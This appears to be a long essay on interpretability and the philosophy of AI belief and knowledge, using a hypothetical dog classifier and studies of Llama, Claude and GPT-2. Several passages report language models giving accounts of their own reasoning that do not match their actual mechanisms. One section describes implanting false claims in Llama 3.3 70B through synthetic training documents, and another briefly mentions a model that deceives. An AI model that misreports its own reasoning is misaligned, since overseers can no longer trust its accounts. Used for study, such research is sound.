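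Maps can mislead even when they are limited to linear ones, as *Parasite Features* later showed. The limit had seemed reasonable because nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained for particular tasks had done so (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025). *Parasite Features* uses the example of a false grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". No competent English model follows this rule, but a model may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another, unrelated direction that changes "is" to "are". A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb.

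The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, uses a carry when it adds two-digit numbers. The researchers could not find a carry that passed the test with rotations, the usual linear maps, but with slightly more flexible maps they found one that controlled the answers well. When they removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model did not use those dimensions, but not proof, because it may have compensated for the loss, as networks sometimes do.

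The position of the inputs was another clue. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the supposed carry, sums with and without a carry were clearly separated, but they lay in a region where the answer did not change, and only the swap moved them far enough to change it. An engineer could test the mammal state the same way, by checking whether ordinary photographs of dogs and lizards fall on opposite sides of the point where the classifier's answer changes.

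### More than one explanation

Even if a state passes all these tests, another explanation may pass them too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example, in which a network copies its input *X*, either 0 or 1, to two internal units *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. "The network uses *A*" and "the network uses *B*" explain its behaviour equally well, and preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because they are equally simple.

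More varied interventions help. With *X* at 0, setting *A* to 1 changes the output to 1, and so does setting *B* to 1. An explanation that leaves out either unit fails to predict one of these results, so only the explanation that includes both units fits them.

Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several error-free circuits (sets of connected components that reproduce the behaviour), several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found signs of multiple explanations in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset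 of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Networks can also behave identically but use different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 networks that all tracked perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest group of units it found that passed more than 90% of swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An engineer who knows how one dog classifier works therefore cannot assume that another with the same training and score works the same way.

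Different explanations of a network can both be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations depend on a chosen level of detail, so one network must have several. For example, the dog classifier may both "detect mammals" and "detect muzzles and ears, and combine them into a mammal detector". A difference is more serious when the explanations imply different behaviour from the network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable choices of method produced different circuits for the same behaviour, and that these circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

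*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits their evidence, not just the one their method happened to find. It also recommends that they report the uncertainty of their results, since they usually give IIA as a single number even though it comes from a limited sample of swaps. The same caution applies to newer tools that describe a network's activations in words, because a fluent description may be only one of several that fit.

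## Telling a weaker proposition from a stronger one

The engineer could show that the classifier has a certain state and relies on it, and still not know whether the state tracks "mammal" or "dog". To find out, the engineer needs to test the classifier on photographs of mammals that are not dogs, such as cats, horses, bats and dolphins.

The engineer should record the state and the answer separately, since they may not agree.

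| State on most non-dog mammals | Answer on the same photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| active | "dog" | The state follows "mammal", and nothing later corrects for the difference |
| active | "not dog" | The state follows "mammal", but another part of the network separates out the dogs |
| inactive | "not dog" | The state may follow "dog"; it does not follow "mammal" |
| inactive | "dog" | The false alarms come from another part of the network |

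The choice of mammals matters as much as their number. If the engineer tested only cats and horses, "furry four-legged animal" would fit the results as well as "mammal". To tell which description is right, the engineer would need to test a mammal such as a dolphin, which has neither fur nor four legs.

The results show what the state responds to, but whether its response to a cat is a mistake depends on what determines the state's content.

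### Precision and recall

Suppose the engineer collects 100 photographs each of dogs, other mammals, other animals and objects. The state is active on 96 of the dogs, 91 of the other mammals, 7 of the other animals and 2 of the objects, or 196 photographs in all. Two numbers describe how well a proposition *A* fits the state *s*:

$$\text{precision}(A)=P(A\mid s),\qquad \text{recall}(A)=P(s\mid A).$$

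Precision is the share of the active cases in which the proposition is true. Recall is the share of the cases in which the proposition is true that activate the state. A common way to combine them is the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

| Proposition | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
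| "This is a dog" | 96/196 = 0.49 | 96/100 = 0.96 | 0.65 |
| "This is a mammal" | 187/196 = 0.95 | 187/200 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "This is an animal" | 194/196 = 0.99 | 194/300 = 0.65 | 0.78 |
| "There is something in this photograph" | 196/196 = 1.00 | 196/400 = 0.49 | 0.66 |

Precision alone favours weak descriptions, so an engineer who relied on it would choose "there is something in this photograph". Recall corrects for this because extra cases in which the state stays inactive lower a weaker description's recall. Moving from "dog" to "mammal" adds 100 photographs, and the state is active on 91 of them, so recall hardly falls. Moving from "mammal" to "animal" adds another 100, but the state is active on only 7, so recall falls much more.

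Without the other mammals, "dog" and "mammal" would both have a precision of 96/105, or 0.91, and a recall of 0.96. Having only a few discriminating inputs can also obscure the difference. If the collection had only ten other mammals and the state were active on nine, the F1 scores would be close, at 0.90 for "dog" and 0.94 for "mammal", even though the state would be active on about the same proportion of other mammals as before. The engineer should therefore report the activation rate on the discriminating inputs separately.

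Researchers often don't measure recall. They commonly check a description of a neuron by showing people the inputs that activate it most and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only what the table calls precision. (They swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it scores as well as "pet" on this check.

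They then tested 18 scoring methods on neurons in image and language models. They made each correct description too specific by removing half of its positive labels at random, or too general by adding random ones until there were twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including F1 and a measure of overlap that divides the number of cases where the description applies and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of these is true. The check on highly activating inputs never detected the extra labels. Most failures occurred with rare concepts, because a method that counts each correct prediction of inactivity as a success will give a high score to almost any description of a neuron that is seldom active.

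### The strongest proposition that survives

One rule for using these results is to ascribe the strongest proposition that passes the tests. If the engineer requires a precision of at least 0.9, "dog" fails but "mammal", "animal" and "there is something in this photograph" pass, so the engineer ascribes "mammal", the strongest of the three. The rule keeps the ascription from becoming trivial, which happens when someone explaining Warfield's handouts looks for the weakest premise that would do.

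The result depends on which inputs the engineer tried. On the developers' collection, "dog" has a precision of 0.91 and is not ruled out, so the rule that later gives "mammal" would at first have supported the developers. Anyone who uses this rule to say what a network knows should list the alternatives that were ruled out, and a new kind of photograph can overturn the conclusion.

Which proposition fits best also depends on the available vocabulary. Suppose that 12 of the 200 mammals faced away from the camera, and that the state was active on only one of these. "This is a mammal seen from the front or side" is then true of 188 photographs, 186 of which activate the state. Its precision is still 0.95, but its recall is 0.99 and its F1 score is 0.97. This proposition is stronger than "mammal" and fits better, but the engineer could not have found it by choosing from a list of animal names.

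With no limit on vocabulary, the rule fails in the opposite direction, by selecting a proposition that is too strong. "This is one of the following 196 photographs", followed by a list of the ones that activated the state, has perfect precision and recall but is useless for predicting what happens with photograph 401. Testing on new photographs rules out such lists but not every contrived description, so researchers still have to decide which descriptions to consider.

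Sometimes no surviving proposition is stronger than all the others. "Mammal" and "furry thing" may both survive, although neither entails the other. If each is false in at most 5% of the active cases, "furry mammal" is false in at most 10%, so it will often survive as well. The engineer therefore has no reason based on precision to leave out "furry". The engineer would have one if the state were also active on photographs of dolphins and hairless dogs.

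### When the rival is an independent proxy

If a proxy and the stated proposition can each be true without the other, telling which one a network uses requires inputs where only the proxy is true and inputs where only the stated proposition is true. Suppose developers train a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A treats seriously ill patients, and 300 of its 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia. At hospital B, 10 of 1,000 do. The images also differ in ways unrelated to disease, such as technicians' markings.

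A network that detected only the hospital would look fairly good. Take one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, at random, and ask how often the network gives the first a higher score, counting ties as half. For a network that scores every X-ray from hospital A above every one from hospital B, the answer is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{300}{310}-\frac{700}{1690}\right)\approx 0.78,$$

compared with 0.5 for guessing.

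Ten patients at hospital B have pneumonia, so "this comes from hospital A" is not weaker than "this shows pneumonia". The developers can therefore test the network on healthy patients from hospital A and patients with pneumonia from hospital B, and a hospital detector will get both groups wrong. They can also test within each hospital, where a hospital detector would score exactly 0.5. A mammal detector would also score 0.5 if the developers tested it on telling dogs from other mammals.

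### Descriptions that a language model writes

Large networks have too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so researchers have used language models to write the descriptions. In an early, very large attempt, GPT-4 described about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the descriptions that GPT-4 itself had scored highly. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the description and sentences containing words that activated the neuron.

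The average F1 score was 0.56. In the terms used here, precision was 0.50 and recall was 0.64, so half of the words that activated a neuron did not fit its description. One neuron, described as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The high marks came from a test that almost never included discriminating inputs. It used ten excerpts of text, five chosen because they strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". To expose the mistake, an excerpt has to contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random ones will is

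$$1-0.999^5\approx 0.005.$$

So the description would nearly always get full marks. Researchers who want discriminating inputs usually have to construct them.

Some descriptions were also too vague to test. One, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", could mean that the neuron responds to all such punctuation or only to periods. A test should separate these weaker and stronger candidates. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which has the same problem.

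Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values between sentences to see whether the output changed as the descriptions implied. On most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. This may reflect the limits of single neurons more than faults in the descriptions, since the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the output as predicted.

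### Scoring every proposition at once

A single neuron can carry evidence about many propositions, so some researchers don't try to choose one. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat its activity as a reason that supports each proposition to some degree. They start with a set of possible situations, such as labelled photographs, and give each one a prior probability *b*. They then multiply the probability of each situation *k* by *e* raised to the neuron's activation *r* in it, and rescale so that the total is 1. The new probability of a proposition *A* is

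$$b^{*}(A)=\frac{\sum_{k\in A}e^{r_k}\,b_k}{\sum_{k}e^{r_k}\,b_k}.$$

The strength with which the neuron supports *A* depends on how much this changes the odds of *A* against its negation, ¬*A*:

$$D(A)=\frac12\log\frac{b^{*}(A)/b^{*}(\neg A)}{b(A)/b(\neg A)}.$$

The neuron supports the proposition if the value is positive and counts against it if the value is negative. A proposition that is certain from the start, such as "there is something in this photograph" in a collection where this is always true, gets no score, which removes the most trivial candidate. A group of neurons can also be scored by adding up their activations in each situation.

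In their main test, Hornischer and Leitgeb applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Neurons supported or opposed particular digits weakly in early layers and strongly in later ones. They then chose a digit and, on images of other digits, altered the activations of the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly supported it. For seven of the ten digits, this made the network output the chosen digit about 60% of the time. In a small language model, altering ten activations changed its classification of film reviews from positive to negative in 97.9% of the cases tried.

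These experiments compare propositions that exclude one another, such as "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The method is less reliable when one candidate entails the other. In the earlier example of the 400 photographs, if all the photographs have equal prior probabilities and the state's value is 0 when it is inactive, the scores depend on its value when it is active.

| Proposition | Active value 1 | Active value 5 |
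|---|---|---|
| "This is a dog" | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| "This is a mammal" | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| "This is an animal" | 0.36 | 1.60 |

"Mammal" ranks first when the active value is 1, and "animal" when it is 5. At high values, the inactive cases have little effect on the score, which depends mostly on how rarely the state is active when the proposition is false. This favours "animal", which is false in only 2 of the 196 active cases. But in many networks an engineer could multiply a neuron's activations by five and divide its outgoing weights by five without changing any of the network's answers. This could change which proposition ranks first, but it should not change which proposition the state carries. The method is therefore better suited to finding states worth testing than to choosing between nested propositions.

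### How weak parts can fix a strong answer

A network that contains only weak propositions can still produce a strong one. Simple addition is an example. Anthropic's researchers found that when their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses at least two pathways in parallel. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gets a total near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gets a total ending in 5. Together, these results give the exact sum, 95.

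Both results are weaker than "the total is 95", and neither is enough to give the answer. If "near 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97, then

$$\{88,89,\dots,97\}\cap\{5,15,25,\dots,95\}=\{95\}.$$

Together the two pathways leave one possible answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. Unlike the night guard, who needed to know that every animal at the kennel was a dog, the network doesn't need a separate guarantee that numbers near 92 are usually 95. If the rough pathway is wrong at most 1% of the time and the last-digit pathway at most 2%, both are right at least 97% of the time, and so is the answer.

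The researchers traced these pathways in a substitute network that only approximates the original, so they also made changes in the original model. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active far outside arithmetic problems, such as in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. The model was about to write the year of publication, which it could work out as 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. Only the last digit changed, and it changed as expected, which is good evidence that the feature carries "ends in 5" and not the full total.

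The researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, and it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method. It had learned to explain sums from explanations that people write, which is a different skill from doing them. Its mistakes might not have revealed the difference either, because a pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate was ten too low.

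Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar method, with many more parts, in four other language models. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each arithmetic operation, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. This also fits the failure, described earlier, to find any carry that a closely related model used.

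Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the sums that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The neurons for the other patterns still added to the right answer's score. Nikankin and colleagues expected the intact model to fail on sums that matched too few patterns, but the sums it got wrong matched slightly more patterns on average than those it got right. On the sums it got wrong, the neurons added less to the correct answer's score. Adding up scores does not give the guarantee found in the two-pathway example, where only one number meets both conditions. To know how far to trust the combined method, researchers have to measure how often the right answer gets the highest total.

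Finding a state for "mammal" in the dog classifier therefore doesn't settle what the whole network can distinguish. Another state might represent "this belongs to a domesticated species", and a third "this belongs to the dog family". Cats are domesticated and wolves belong to the dog family, but hardly anything except a dog fits both descriptions. The engineer has to look for such combinations before telling the developers that their network knows only about mammals.

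### Legal turns and street maps

Sometimes a network needs only the weaker proposition to give one good answer, and testing for the stronger one takes a series of answers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language-style networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "north-east". Given the street plan, "the taxi is at this intersection" entails "the taxi can go north or east from here". The second proposition is weaker, because many intersections allow the same turns, but a network needs only that proposition to choose a legal next move.

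A version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full illustrates the problem. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Two different positions may allow the same next move, and the same hundred moves after that, before one allows a move that the other does not. A discriminating input is therefore a series of moves that is legal from one position and illegal from the other.

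Vafa and colleagues built two tests from this idea. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes differ in the intersection reached or the destination, and the network should identify the continuations that are valid after one route but not the other. They trained networks on shortest paths, on shortest paths with random changes to street lengths, and on random walks.

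| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Here precision is the share of the network's proposed separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that it proposes. A perfect map would score 1 on all three measures. The networks also performed badly with detours. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with the legal move that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6% for the network trained on shortest paths. The random-walk network's routes were all still valid with 10% of moves replaced, but only 51% were valid with 75% replaced. A map that the researchers drew from this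 network's routes included streets running in impossible directions. They concluded that none of the networks had come close to recovering the real street plan.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. From its activations they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the network's recorded position to an intersection where a different turn would lead to the destination. The network then chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections and 0% when they made no change. A list of legal turns would not usually be enough to pick out the one that leads to the destination, so this is good evidence that the network uses the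 stronger proposition.

The network's mistakes came from confusing one intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep them separate, so their signals overlap. Long rides that are still far from the destination were very rare in training, and on these the signal for the true position weakens and another can become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They also examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test. In every pair, the network identified the shared intersection correctly at the end of both routes and went wrong only later.

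The other two networks did poorly by the same measure. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in the network trained on shortest paths, and 17.1% in the network trained on altered ones. All three networks almost always chose legal turns, but only one had a faithful map. The output tests correctly ranked that network highest, but made its map look much less accurate than it was.

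The network that has the map also uses the weaker proposition. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network during training on random walks and found that it seemed to group intersections by their legal turns before it could reliably tell them apart. Most of this grouping remained after it had learned the individual intersections. As a result, when the larger network briefly mistakes one intersection for another, the two usually allow the same turns, so its next move is usually still legal. It can often recover the correct position from its record of the last few moves.

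## From internal state to belief and knowledge

Even if the engineer can show that the classifier's state means "this is a mammal" and that the classifier's answers depend on it, that doesn't make the state a belief. Chalmers allows that a thermostat represents the temperature, but few people would say that it believes the room is cold. On the usual analysis, knowledge requires belief, so anyone who says that the classifier knows "dog" or "mammal" has to explain what else a belief needs.

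### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what a language model writes. The usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't suit these systems. An economist can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if the chosen claim is true, but a language model cannot receive the dollar and may have no desire for it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating such a state as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

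The first is accuracy, which means the marks should be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because those beliefs are supposed to explain its success. Researchers can test this by running a probe on settled facts, but the probe may be detecting one of the many other properties that coincide with truth on those facts. Azaria and Mitchell built truth probes from statements without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

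An internal state that seems to mark a sentence as true can be interpreted in other ways. It might represent "this sentence is true and easy to check online", which is a stronger proposition than "this sentence is true". Or it might represent "most Westerners believe this sentence", which neither implies that the sentence is true nor follows from it. Testing the network on well-known facts can't distinguish these three interpretations, because such facts tend to fit all of them.

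Coherence requires the marks to obey the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that gives a probability of 0.7 to "even" and 0.7 to "odd" is incoherent. So is a model that, for the same photograph, gives 0.9 to "this is a dog" and 0.6 to "this is a mammal", whatever the photograph shows. Coherence alone is not enough, because a mark for what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as a mark for truth.

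Uniformity means that the same method of reading truth from a model's internal state works across subjects such as cities, numbers and people. Researchers can test this by fitting a probe on one subject and applying it unchanged to another. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between ordinary and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for researchers' benefit. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them systematically.

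The last standard is use, which researchers can test by reversing the state for a sentence and checking whether this worsens the model's behaviour in the way a false belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money. If reversing the state for "75 is bigger than 50" makes the model recommend the $75 one as the cheaper one, the model was using that state. Most cases are harder to test because nobody knows the model's overall method. True beliefs would help a model that deceives people as much as one that informs them, but the two models' outputs would be quite different.

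The mammal state does well on accuracy and use, since it is accurate about mammals and suppressing it changes the classifier's answer. Coherence hardly applies, because Herrmann and Levinstein want belief to extend to combinations such as "this is a mammal and it is asleep", and the classifier has no states for these. Uniformity hardly applies either, though we can check whether the state also works on sketches or photographs taken at night. So the state is at best a very limited kind of belief. A language model that accepts photographs has a better chance of meeting all four standards.

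### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also study belief by putting a false claim into a model and seeing how far its effects spread. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims, one at a time, mainly in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible (a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league) to absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square).

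They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive instruction in the prompt. The second edited the model's weights directly to link a subject to a new fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, and on an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three parts: how widely the model applies the claim, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model's internal states for the claim resemble those for true statements. To test how widely the model applied the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F), they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.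 They then challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

Prompted models applied the claims widely but often gave them up when challenged. Direct edits tended to change one consequence of a claim and leave the others unchanged. Training on documents did well on both kinds of test and often produced internal states like those for genuine facts. It was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

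The prompted models show that a model can apply a claim without believing it, even when the application is several steps removed from the claim. People do the same when they reason from a supposition they know to be false. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because another language model judged the replies and the researchers left out ambiguous ones.

Some of these tests also require less than the exact claim. The model needs the figure of 450°F to write the oven code, but it can raise the maintenance estimate using only the weaker proposition that cakes bake at an unusually high temperature. So success on the more remote questions doesn't show that the model is using the exact claim. Even a deep belief in that claim isn't knowledge, because cakes don't bake at 450°F.

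### Judging a model by its outputs

Some philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, hold that whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in its behaviour, whatever its internal design. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni tested a limited version of this idea on four families of language models, each with and without extended reasoning. In a typical problem, the model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. It also named the attribute that mattered most.

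For each model and subject, they used the choices on 400 problems to fit the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f .$$

Here *p* is the probability of choosing the first drug, *d* is how many levels better that drug is on attribute *f*, and *β* is the weight of that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1 and efficacy 1.5, and the first drug is two levels better on safety and one level worse on efficacy. Safety then contributes +2 and efficacy −1.5. If the drugs are otherwise equal and *β*₀ is zero, the formula predicts the model will choose the first drug, mainly because of safety.

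On 100 new problems per subject, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute the model named matched the formula's main attribute only 61.0% of the time. Some, but not all, of the mismatches were near-ties. In 314 mismatches from three of the settings, Freedman and Toni removed the ratings for one attribute at a time. Removing the formula's main attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. They conclude that the models have at most a weak form of belief, limited to choices like these. Their results also give a reason not to rely on a network's own report of which proposition it used.

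Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that neither successful action nor correct explanation is enough for understanding, and that the action must also be based on the explanation. When language models tried to make compiled programs run better, they could observe little of what determined the result, and their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they adjusted the settings used to train other models, they could observe more, and their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. These are only two tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined 61-point difference runs from 33 to 91.

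The result is evidence against inferring understanding from either success or a fluent explanation alone. It is less of a problem for Schwitzgebel's view, because both failures were visible in the outputs, and someone who judges by behaviour could require actions and explanations to agree. A harder case would be two dog classifiers that give the same answer to every possible photograph, one by detecting mammals and the other by looking up the answer in a vast list. On a purely behavioural view, they believe the same things, although only the first has an internal state that corresponds to "mammal".

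### Whether the states aim at truth

Other sceptics grant that language models may represent the world but deny that these representations are beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set out the argument in *Are Language Models Rational?*, although they think it fails for some models. They first note that people can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow knows nothing. So learning something from a language model doesn't show that the model believes it.

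Beliefs are supposed to be true. Someone who wrongly believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Training on text alone adjusts a model to predict how the text continues. If a simpler but false picture of the world predicted the text better, the states that made up that picture would be doing what training selected them to do. Truth would be useful to such a model, but it would not be the standard its states had to meet, so on this argument they would not be beliefs.

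Herrmann and Levinstein answer the cruder objection that a language model merely predicts the next word. They say that what a system was selected to do does not determine how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people still track the truth about some things. This reply also challenges the argument about standards, though it doesn't answer it directly, since that argument allows that models may track truth. Evolution did not select human brain states for truth as such either, so if selection sets the standard, human beliefs may only have to be useful to meet it.

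Hofweber and colleagues reply that many models receive further training in which people rate the models' answers. If the ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become part of the standard that a model's states must meet. This is reasonable in principle, but raters can reward only what seems true to them. The standard could then be closer to "a rater would accept this", which is an independent proxy for truth. Similarly, the dog classifier's training rewarded matches with labels that the developers meant to be true.

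In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If they are right, further experiments on models alone are unlikely to settle the question.

### Five definitions of knowledge

To see how accounts of knowledge treat the two propositions, suppose that the sceptics are wrong and the classifier has two true beliefs about a photograph of a Labrador. Its internal state is a belief that this is a mammal, and its answer is a belief that this is a dog.

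Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and asked researchers how much they agreed with each. Of the 105 people who replied, about half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Definition | What it requires | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The proposition is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
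| Justified true belief | The proposition is true, and the model believes it and has a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The proposition is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | The proposition is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | As for true belief, but only probably and only for relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

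Under the true-belief definition, the classifier knows neither proposition. "This is a dog" entails "this is not a cat", and "this is a mammal" entails "this has a backbone", but nothing in the classifier corresponds to either conclusion. The definition is too strict for people as well, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe.

The prediction definition is more realistic because it counts only relevant consequences. The classifier might know "dog" at a kennel that boards only dogs, where "this is not a cat" hardly matters, but it would not know "dog" at a shelter that also takes in cats, where that consequence matters a great deal.

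Under the justification definition, the result depends on what counts as a justification. One option Fierro and colleagues consider is tracing the belief to training data that states the proposition. This favours "dog", because the developers labelled Labradors "dog" and never labelled anything "mammal". If a justification is instead a reliable indication of truth, the mammal state justifies "mammal" better than "dog", because it indicates a mammal wherever the photograph comes from.

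The definition based on intellectual virtue comes from Linda Zagzebski. In one of her examples, a conscientious judge convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence, but someone has secretly swapped him with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person by accident. When the classifier at the shelter answers "dog" for a Labrador, it is right in much the same way, because it would have given that answer for almost any mammal. It does not detect a mammal by accident, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a classifier to be motivated by truth.

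Treating knowledge as basic doesn't clearly establish what a network knows, because nobody has identified a separate store of knowledge in these networks. If everything the network outputs counts as knowledge, then when the classifier mislabels a cat as a dog, it "knows" that the cat is a dog. Fierro and colleagues recommend other definitions.

Fierro and colleagues also tried the definitions on Llama 3 8B, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. They conclude that the model does not know the proposition under the true-belief definition but does under two others, because it could give a correct step-by-step explanation and because "mammals do not lay eggs" is usually a good guide. The answers may not actually contradict each other, since "mammals do not lay eggs" allows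 for exceptions in ordinary English, just as "birds fly" does. Also, the model's original answer may not have been based on the explanation it could give.

When asked whether language models know anything now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought such models could know things in theory.

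### Tacit and instrumental knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge, which lies between storing a rule and merely behaving as if one followed it. A system has tacit knowledge if a single internal structure is responsible for all the outputs that fit a pattern. A traditional expert system instead stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up. A network that sorts cats from dogs may behave as if it followed both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat", whatever happens inside it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's account to language models.

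An intervention can test whether a model uses one structure to get from every sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location to "Paris" or has memorized each sentence separately. Changing a shared structure should change the answer to all of the sentences, while changing one memorized sentence will affect only that sentence's answer.

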